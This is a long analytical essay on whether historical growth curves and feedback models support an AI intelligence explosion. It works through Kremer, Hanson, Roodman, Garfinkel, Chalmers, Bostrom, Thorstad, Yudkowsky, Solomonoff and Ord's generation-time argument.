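
1. Each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, so more people produce more ideas.
2. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast, in percentage terms.
3. Before modern times, better technology meant more people, because families grew until there was again only just enough food.
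4. So when the population was twice as large, it grew at twice the percentage rate.

If a population *N* grows at the rate *cN*, where *c* is a constant, its size over time follows a hyperbola. Kremer checked the idea against a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. By 1500 the largest, in Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, and on tiny Flinders Island the people had died out. Kremer's argument predicts this order, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

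This argument rests on a cause and on conditions that could stop holding, so it doesn't depend on history having a direction. The third condition failed first, when people in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries began to have fewer children as they became richer. World population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. About 8.3 billion people were alive when von Foerster's Friday passed. A forecaster who had Kremer's steps would at least have known what to watch, whereas the curve alone gave no warning of the slowdown.

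The second step is also open to doubt. It assumes that the same number of people always raises technology by the same percentage, but Bloom and colleagues found that modern research needs more and more people to achieve the same percentage gain. That would slow the acceleration, but it would stop it only if the rising difficulty of finding ideas cancelled the effect of having more people to look for them.

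### Hanson's modes and Roodman's date

The economist Robin Hanson described the same history differently in a 2000 paper. He found three periods of roughly steady exponential growth, which he called modes, in two million years of estimated world output. The economy doubled about every 230,000 years in the hunting mode, about every 900 years in the farming mode and, depending on how he fitted the curve, about every 6 to 15 years in the industrial mode. Growth was therefore about 250 times faster in the farming mode than in the hunting mode, and 60 to 150 times faster again in the industrial mode. If another change of mode brought a similar jump, the economy would double in about nine days to three months. Hanson said this only "weakly" suggested that such a mode might appear within a century.

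The caution was right, since three modes provide only two jumps. Hanson's forecast needs an unusual form of the continuation premise, that the series of jumps will continue, and growth within one mode doesn't show when the next will begin. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that the choice between modes and a smooth curve changes the forecast. If growth comes in modes, it may stay at its present rate for a long time and then jump, whereas if it follows a hyperbola, the rate should already be rising. Hanson later used his modes in a debate with Yudkowsky.

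David Roodman, an economist at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most sophisticated attempt to fit a smooth curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) since 10,000 BC. His model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of futures. Its central relationship is

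growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is gross world product and *s* and *B* are numbers he estimated from the data. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, as in Kremer's argument. Roodman's estimate was about 0.55, so doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling then takes 68 per cent as long as the last, and the total still goes to infinity at a finite date. Starting from the actual output of 2019, the median date was 2047.

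Leaving random shocks aside, an economy that follows the formula and is now growing at a rate *g* reaches infinity in 1/(*Bg*) years. To get there in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing at about 6.5 per cent in 2019. It was growing at about 3 per cent, which would put the date at about 2080. So the model arrives at 2047 partly because it overestimates recent growth. Roodman acknowledges that it fits the steady growth of recent decades poorly.

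Roodman didn't believe that growth would become infinite either. He called the near-certainty of an explosion implausible, and found that the infinities disappear if the model includes natural resources that growth can use up. Explosion can then turn into collapse. In a more popular account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) draws the modest conclusion that the range of possible futures is wide. The long record counts against assuming that growth will stay at a few per cent a year forever, but it doesn't show what would replace that rate.

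Roodman therefore needs only the continuation premise, applied to the relationship between size and growth. Output is the formula's only variable, so wars, laws, budgets and demand can enter it only as random shocks. Anyone who takes the 2047 date literally must also assume that growth depends on output alone, which comes close to the self-propulsion premise.

### One long acceleration or one break?

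Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the data couldn't support any of this. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) made two main objections.

Nobody measured the ancient economy. Estimates of output before modern times are mostly estimates of population, which are often little better than guesses. The US Census Bureau's collection of published figures puts world population at between 170 and 400 million in the year 1, and between 254 and 345 million in the year 1000. Depending on which estimates a researcher picks, population doubled over those thousand years or fell by more than a third. These estimates are too uncertain to support a claim that growth was slowly speeding up during this period.

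Garfinkel's other objection would hold even if the data were perfect. Suppose the economy grew by 0.05 per cent a year from the start of farming until 1800 and by 3 per cent a year ever since, with no connection between size and growth in either period. The economy would still be larger at every date after 1800 than at any date before, so a formula that links growth to size would seem to fit and would predict even faster growth. The apparent fit would come from a single event, the Industrial Revolution. One way to check for this is to look for acceleration in the data from before 1800 alone, and Garfinkel found little good evidence of it.

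More recent work on population partly supports him. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years. Growth then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700. If the early figures can be trusted, this gradual acceleration is evidence against a single clean break.

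If these arguments depend so heavily on the Industrial Revolution, it matters whether a revolution of that kind was bound to happen. Historians disagree about what caused it. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as developed as England until the late eighteenth century. He argued that England then escaped a shortage of land because it had conveniently located coal and colonies across the Atlantic. He estimated that Britain would have needed 23 million acres of pasture to replace the American cotton it imported in 1830 with home-grown wool, which was more than all of Britain's farmland.

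Robert Allen attributes the timing to prices. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour paid for themselves in Britain and often nowhere else. He calculated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, earned a return of nearly 40 per cent a year in England and 2 or 3 per cent in France, and lost money in India. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since disputed how much English spinners were paid, which Allen's figures depend on.

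In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr argues that European thinkers after Francis Bacon came to believe that useful knowledge could keep improving human life. He adds that Europe's division into rival states protected these thinkers, because a writer in trouble with one ruler could move to another state. If he is right, a belief in progress helped to cause the sharpest bend in the curve that later writers used as evidence for progress.

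On all three accounts, industrial growth needed something that a large population doesn't automatically supply. China had far more people than Britain, but Britain industrialised first. A defender of the hyperbola can reply that coal, wages and ideas explain why industrialisation began in Britain around 1800, and that with enough people trying, it would have begun somewhere before long. Nobody can test this, because there was only one Industrial Revolution and the rest of the world learned from it. But even a delay would matter to anyone using the curve to predict a date. In 1700 the world economy was growing by perhaps 0.3 per cent a year, and an economist then using Roodman's value of *B* would have put the singularity at around 2300.

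Roodman argued in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer found, when the important question is whether it is greater than 0. Any positive value eventually gives a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, but data containing one large jump in growth will give a positive *B* whether or not size contributed to the jump.

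Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, conceded more in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. He called the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth and said he was far from confident. Such an ambiguous fit is compatible with a forecast of explosive growth but gives little reason to believe it.

The best defence relies on Kremer's steps instead of reading a date from the curve. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) says any theory has to explain both why world output accelerated over 10,000 years and why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. He argues that growth theory, combined with the fall in birth rates, explains both. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas. Once richer families stopped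 having more children, more output no longer led to more workers, and the acceleration ended.

AI could restore the missing link if it can replace human workers, because a company can spend its profits on more computers to do their work. Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, concluded that growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". Even if Garfinkel were right about every ancient number, that would not refute this argument about AI, which depends on whether machines can do the work and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

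## Arguments that set historical curves aside, 2008–2024

Other defenders of the intelligence explosion reject historical curves as evidence. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said they were not assuming that Moore's law would continue, that better hardware would bring better software, that technology grows exponentially, or even that AI progress would speed up. They compared an intelligence explosion to the eye, which evolved many times by different routes, and argued that people underestimate how likely something is when it can happen in several ways.

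Their account of what would follow human-level AI does not depend on a historical trend. A machine as capable as a person could run on more hardware, copy itself in minutes and edit its own code. They did use a trend, though a weak one, to argue that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. Even if chips improve more slowly than exponentially, they wrote, computers will be far more powerful in a few decades. Rejecting that claim would weaken their case for the date, but not their account of what would follow.

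The comparison with eyes is less convincing. Several routes help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Five independent routes with a 20 per cent chance each give a 67 per cent chance that at least one works, but if a single obstacle would block all five, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Rapidly diminishing returns could be such an obstacle. Biologists can also count the lineages in which eyes evolved, but nobody has seen an intelligence explosion.

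### Past growth or its causes?

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson took what psychologists call the outside view, which means ignoring the details of a case and asking how similar cases turned out. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips.

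Hanson's similar cases were the jumps to farming and industry that he had described in 2000, and the arrivals of animal brains and of humans. He expected another such jump but doubted that one machine would cause it. He argued that tools often help to improve other tools, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have greatly changed the world's growth rate.

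Yudkowsky (2013) replied in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with an argument from economics, the Lucas critique. Economists had observed that inflation and unemployment tended to move in opposite directions. When the US Federal Reserve tried to use this pattern to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the pattern changed. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a curve measured under one policy may not hold under another. Yudkowsky argues that human brains of roughly constant design produced all the technological progress on record, and that self-improving AI would change that condition. Popper had made much the same point about trends, but Yudkowsky believes in the explosion and uses the point against other people's curves.

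When Eliezer Yudkowsky met Ray Kurzweil, he asked why Kurzweil's chart of Moore's law continued on its usual path even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because chips improve because engineers work on them, not because time passes. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience the equivalent of the time from Socrates to Alan Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be strange if it still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

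Yudkowsky proposes studying the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself, instead of a curve. The returns could be tiny. If the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 3, and putting those 3 units back in raises the gain only to 3.0013. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". With much higher returns, each round of improvement would make a bigger one possible.

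He lists about a dozen observations that might indicate which it will be, but they support different answers. For example, multiplying a chess program's computing power brings only linear gains in its rating, while chip makers' growing investment has produced exponential growth in computing power. He concludes that no single law covers them all, and that people who take the outside view choose different precedents. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have "a 0% success rate". The commenter was making a claim about history as much as Kurzweil was, by classing AI with failed prophecies rather than with the steam engine.

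Yudkowsky's argument assumes some continuity, though less than Kurzweil's. He argues that it would be an odd coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as AI systems took over the research. That is reasonable for the first few rounds, but faster researchers also use up the easy improvements faster, so they would soon reach any point where progress gets much harder. Yudkowsky accepts that such a point may come, but expects a "bonanza" before it.

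Hanson objected that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. Nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge" the way manufacturers count transistors, and Yudkowsky concedes that his own model gave only vague, qualitative predictions. He is right that past growth rates might not hold after a change in who does the research, but that leaves the new rate unknown. His confidence that it would be much higher rests on informal comparisons between minds.

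### Chalmers and the missing defeaters

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument in numbered premises so that opponents have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. Within centuries, somebody will create AI.
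2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries.

Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to all four lines.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present this argument and complained, in an article for IEET, a technology think tank, that the repeated clause meant "absent anything that may get in the way". That would make the argument nearly empty. Chalmers's paper defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. War, lack of interest, a ban and a shortage of resources can all be defeaters. Diminishing returns would instead refute the argument, because they would mean that the systems lacked that ability.

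Because Chalmers's argument allows for defeaters, it has no hidden premise that progress propels itself. Someone who expects the money or electricity to run out can accept every step. But the conclusion is not a forecast until someone estimates how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers considered it far from obvious that there would be any. When he discussed a government ban on advanced AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, for fear that another country would develop the technology first.

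Chalmers relies on past progress for the second premise. He writes that "given the way that computer technology always advances", it is natural to expect AI+ just after AI. His more careful argument is that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, and then extend it. But he expects a directly programmed AI to be improvable because "almost every program that has yet been written" was. This is a modest continuation premise, since it covers only the step just past human level and allows decades for it. He refuses to use hardware trends to predict when AI will arrive, because he thinks the main obstacle is software.

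The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each generation, starting at 10 per cent, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Good's fifth step raises the same issue, which no doctrine about history settles.

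Chalmers offers little evidence that design ability rises with intelligence. He points out that the difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that the two rise together.

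A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks argued in parody that, because teaching teachers is a form of teaching, a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". In his reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers says that the proportionality thesis may fail for teaching because the pupils' brains have limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, and its flaw has nothing to do with belief in progress. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis.

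### Bostrom's ratio

The opening of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a graph of world output over 10,000 years that looks like a single right angle. The argument about what follows human-level AI doesn't use this graph. It uses a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. If a team supplies 100 hours of good work a week and each unit takes 20 hours, the system gains five units a week. The ratio is almost true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone says how the two quantities change. Bostrom works through a case in which growth explodes:

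1. People apply constant effort to a system, and its capacity doubles every 18 months.
2. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before, for the same effort. So recalcitrance halves whenever capacity doubles.
3. The system then begins to do some of the work itself, in proportion to its intelligence.
4. Effort now rises while recalcitrance falls, so growth is hyperbolic.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this chapter, describes a "crossover" after which most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI. If we count from the point when the AI and the people contribute equally, capacity doubles in 7.5 months and the formula reaches infinity after 18 months.

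Thorstad noticed that the first step comes from a historical trend in computing. Bostrom describes the 18 months as roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. This version of the explosion depends on the claim that improvement gets easier as systems get better, and that claim comes from the same trend. Bostrom introduces it with "suppose", which makes it an illustration rather than a prediction, but the trend is the only reason he gives for supposing it.

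Thorstad also argues that Bostrom misreads the trend. Effort was not constant, since keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, according to Bloom and colleagues. And the fact that hardware doubled every 18 months does not mean that intelligence did. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

The point about researchers is weaker than it looks because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, while Bloom and colleagues measured the effort needed for a given percentage gain. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, and so did the number added each year. With 18 times the researchers, the effort per added transistor fell more than 150,000-fold. That drop is smaller than Bostrom's formula requires, but if intelligence rose in step with transistors, growth would still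 be faster than exponential.

Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his claim that intelligence improves much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. If intelligence has risen by about the same amount each year while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, recalcitrance has gone up, and the model no longer produces an explosion.

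But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a player with a 400-point lead scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores, at any level of play. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating, but each new version outscores the last by about ten to one. Chalmers had warned that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. The relevant measure for an intelligence explosion is how quickly a system finds further improvements to AI, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts capture.

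### The rest of Thorstad's case

Thorstad gives four other reasons to doubt that AI could grow so fast for so long. First, extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find because the easiest are found first. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Third, bottlenecks can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Fourth, physical limits and shortages eventually stop most growth.

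These objections differ in strength. Calling an intelligence explosion extraordinary means giving it a low probability before looking at the specific evidence, and that probability depends on what the explosion is compared with. Thorstad's comparison with ordinary growth is sensible, but it assumes that AI will behave like the things that grew before it. The ten-to-one bottleneck would prevent growth of many orders of magnitude, but it would still let researchers do ten years' work in one. Chalmers agrees that physical limits exist and argues only that it would be surprising if evolution had left humans close to them.

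The fishing argument is the best of the four. Thorstad anticipates the reply that machines are better researchers and answers that the scarcity of easy ideas is "a feature of problems, not agents". That seems right, but better researchers might still find the remaining ideas faster than the supply shrinks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns in this way. If so, the dispute is about which of these two rates is larger.

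Thorstad also examines Bostrom's five reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Three describe likely improvements (refining the first computer emulation of a brain, feeding a system more knowledge, and giving it more hardware) but don't show that the gains would be explosive. Bostrom illustrates the second with a system that absorbs the Library of Congress. Companies have since trained language models on comparable amounts of text, which made the models far more capable but not superintelligent overnight. In the other two, a single clever insight produces superintelligence, or general reasoning becomes good enough for a system to improve itself. Thorstad says these only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

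Thorstad's 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible" and said that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". The published version calls the assumptions "undersupported" and adds "though others may disagree". The milder wording fits the evidence better, since Thorstad shows only that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't established rapid growth.

### Did the surveys smuggle in the singularity?

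Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the change is inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it is likely. Weak skeptics such as Modis also make long-range forecasts but use different curves, and strong skeptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

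This division describes writers' confidence well but their reasons less well. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must believe that "technology will continue to progress at an exponential rate". Chalmers's argument doesn't require that belief, and Muehlhauser and Salamon explicitly decline to assume it.

They also criticize Bostrom's use of expert surveys, instead of Kurzweil's curves, to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. They argue that ideas about the singularity were so common among AI researchers that the surveys probably measured those ideas. In their view, using the surveys therefore hides the influence of singularity thinking and makes the predictions look scientific.

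In support, they note that only 31 per cent of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators, Vincent Müller and Bostrom. People who think human-level AI is a serious topic are also more likely to answer questions about it, a problem Müller and Bostrom acknowledged.

The survey's subgroups provide a rough test of how much the choice of respondents mattered. Among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, who should have been the most enthusiastic, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2040. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, it was 2050. The choice of respondents therefore seems to have moved the date by about a decade. It made more difference to estimates of the explosion itself. The whole sample's median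 estimate was a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, while the most-cited researchers' was 50 per cent.

A 2016 survey reduced the selection problem by polling researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Thorstad reports that their median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within about 40 years and a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years after that. More than half gave a weakened version of the explosion argument a probability above 40 per cent.

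These results show that enthusiasts were overrepresented and that this affected the answers. The surveys recorded dates and probabilities but not the reasoning behind them, so the results don't show that respondents reasoned from a belief about history. Researchers could test this by asking people whether they accept something like Kurzweil's law and comparing the two groups' dates, but Fisher and Severini cite no such study. Even if Fisher and Severini are right, Bostrom's ratio doesn't depend on the surveys, because they cover when human-level AI will arrive and the ratio concerns what happens afterwards.

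Bostrom's own writing provides better evidence of dependence on historical curves. An earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argues openly from Moore's law, saying that computing power would increase a thousandfold in ten years at the latest doubling time of twelve months. The 18-month doubling in *Superintelligence* reflects the same reasoning.

### Apes, people and the escalator

When these writers avoid economic and technological curves, they often turn to evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans have science and cities. Yudkowsky points out that humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and get far more than four times the results. Later advances also did not take much longer to evolve than earlier ones. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*.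 So brains did not become rapidly harder to improve, at least along this path.

The philosopher Mary Midgley would have been suspicious of a scale that runs from mouse to chimpanzee to human to superintelligence. It looks very like what she criticised in *Evolution as a Religion* (1985) as the escalator fallacy, the belief that evolution moves steadily upward to humanity and then to something higher. In Darwin's theory, species branch out and adapt to their surroundings, and a tapeworm is as much a product of evolution as a human.

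The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained in *Full House* (1996) how complexity can increase even if nothing pushes it upwards. Life began near the lowest possible level of complexity, so it had more room to spread upwards than downwards. Suppose 1,024 lineages start at level 1, and at each step each has an equal chance of moving up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there instead of moving down. After ten steps, on average, one lineage has reached level 11 and the mean level has risen to about 3, but level 1 is still the most common, with 252 lineages. Gould argued that bacteria still dominate life on Earth in much the same way.

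Biologists who stress convergent evolution reply that similar traits often evolve independently. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and crows, apes and octopuses all solve problems well although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like human intelligence was therefore likely to evolve eventually. These cases show that natural selection can produce a fair degree of intelligence by several routes, but only one lineage has built telescopes, and the cases don't show that selection usually favours greater intelligence.

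Neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky needs to assume that evolution has a drive towards intelligence, so both arguments survive if we deny that premise. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who do have foresight should be able to produce it faster. This would still follow if intelligence were an accident, as long as the accident was not too improbable. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on how hard it was to improve brains in a lineage where selection happened to favour better brains.

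Both arguments face a different problem because they rely on evidence from our own lineage, which did evolve intelligence. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the people asking how easily it evolves would live on that planet. Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised this point in their commentary on Chalmers's paper, and Chalmers agreed that it weakens the evolutionary argument enough to make that argument secondary to his argument that people could copy the workings of a brain. The octopus helps the evolutionary argument, because we could ask the question even if octopus intelligence had never evolved. Yudkowsky's comparison has a similar bias. If brains were easy to improve in some lineages and hard in others, the beings who study brain evolution would probably belong to one of the easy ones.

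The objection that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale is easier to answer. Chalmers shows that his argument doesn't need the concept of intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. Whether science or military planning would improve along with programming is a separate question, and Chalmers says it is still open how far such abilities are correlated.

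### Brains or accumulated technique

The comparison with apes also assumes that humans became dominant because of their brains. In a 2009 essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes this dominance to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" and suggests that brain power is the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. They argue that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. A person born 20,000 years ago probably had much the same brain as a modern engineer, but had no mathematics, metal or books.

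This undermines any simple inference from bigger brains to greater power. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, goes further and suggests that people became intelligent partly because they needed to model one another to plan together. On that account, individual and group intelligence developed together and are hard to separate.

Jebari and Lundborg also argue that techne varies more between people than intelligence does, so machines would overtake human techne gradually rather than explosively. A program might surpass a beginner years before it surpasses an expert with a good laboratory. But machines that overtake people gradually could still improve quickly afterwards. Machines can also acquire much of human techne at once by training on what people have written, and can copy what one machine learns to all the others. They would take longer to acquire unwritten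 skills and results that require new experiments.

Yudkowsky starts from the same fact, that brains have stayed roughly constant while technology advanced. He argues that because nobody has ever been able to use discoveries to build a better brain, we can't learn from history how much a better brain would help. Jebari and Lundborg take the same history to show how much people can achieve without one. Both inferences are reasonable, but they lead to different expectations about AI research. More intelligent systems should speed it up a great deal if progress depends mainly on better ideas, but will spend much of their time waiting if it depends mainly on experiments, equipment and practical experience.

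## Feedback models of automated AI research, 1985–2026

Computer scientists and economists have tried to put this disagreement into equations, with separate terms for researchers and the equipment they need. The equations replace a story about history with a few numbers, but those numbers still have to be estimated, mostly from past data.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published an early feedback model in 1985. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed in two years, and AI systems running on them then do all the work of making computers faster. After the first doubling these systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, the speed reaches infinity after four years.

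The original model included money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that a dollar bought twice as much computing power every four years, and that the world's few thousand creative computer scientists were responsible. He then added two rules:

1. Spending on AI adds artificial computer scientists to the human ones. The more computing power a dollar buys, the more of them it adds.
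2. Computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the total number of computer scientists, human and artificial.

When the artificial scientists equal the human ones in number, the doubling time of computing power falls from four years to two. How soon the equations reach infinity depends on the budget. If a year's spending could at first buy the equivalent of the whole human community, they reach it in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they take about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. With no budget there is no explosion, and computing power keeps doubling every four years. The equations require a figure for funding, whereas Good's argument does not.

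Solomonoff estimated that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million by 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, that put the infinity point around 2036. The date also depended on someone finding a general theory of problem solving by then, which he thought could take one to fifty years.

Solomonoff did not expect a literal infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold. He openly identified his weakest assumption, that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Past reductions in cost had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Kurzweil later presented the same series of inventions as evidence of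 a law.

Ord adds that faster thinking alone would not keep chips improving on this schedule, because chip-making also needs capital and each new generation takes time to produce. Most recent models therefore hold the supply of chips fixed to test whether better software would be enough.

### The equation in its current form

These models adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Economists call it semi-endogenous, because growth comes from research inside the model but fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. The version for AI has four steps:

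1. More researchers produce more, but they also duplicate one another's work. Research effort is therefore *L*^*λ*, where *L* is the amount of labour and *λ* is at most 1.
2. Ideas get harder to find. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software, a given effort improves it by a percentage that shrinks in proportion to *A*^(−*β*).
3. Once AI systems do the research, efficiency multiplies labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers.
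4. With computing power fixed, these steps combine into

rate of change of *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, so that *r* is 1.1. When efficiency doubles, so does the number of artificial researchers, which raises research effort by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. Ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 7 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last. If *β* is 0.7 instead, *r* is 0.9 and each doubling takes about 107 per cent as long as the last.

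If the first doubling takes one year, growth proceeds like this:

| *r* | 32-fold gain | 1,024-fold gain | Million-fold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 years | 13.9 years | 41.8 years | never |
| 1.0 | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 20.0 years | never |
| 1.1 | 4.4 years | 7.5 years | 11.2 years | 14.9 years |

This is Good's fifth step in measurable form. The gains accelerate if *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning the extra labour more than offsets the harder problems. But the threshold matters less than it seems. After five doublings, the highest and lowest rows are only about seventeen months apart. And if the first doubling took a month instead of a year, even an *r* of 0.9 would bring a million-fold gain in three and a half years. Good's conclusion that machines would leave people far behind could therefore be true whether *r* is above or below 1.

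Ord points out that *A* measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the model strictly describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He treats the model as something like a lower limit, because the artificial researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Why the length of a cycle matters

In this equation, even the smallest improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, improvements arrive in rounds, because somebody has to design a change, test it and often train a new model before the next round can benefit. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes to infinity.

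Suppose *r* is 2, efficiency starts at 1, and *k* is 1 per round. In the continuous equation, efficiency reaches infinity in the time one round takes. If the improvements instead arrive at the end of each round, efficiency goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but efficiency is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any rule for the size of the gains, as long as rounds have a fixed length.

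Reaching infinity in a finite time would require infinitely many rounds, so the rounds have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, they all fit into four years. If the rounds instead take 2 years, 1 year, ⅔ of a year, ½ a year and so on, a thousand of them take 15 years and a million take 29, and the total has no limit. Ord proves that growth has an asymptote exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. Equal gains in every round are enough if the rounds shrink fast enough.

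The usual case is therefore growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. It happens whenever rounds have a minimum length and each round's gain grows more than proportionally with the system's current capability. The continuous equation excludes this case, because any *r* above 1 leads to infinity. If a company's AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, a forecaster using that equation would infer a singularity, but Ord shows that this pattern, continued forever, gives a finite value at every date.

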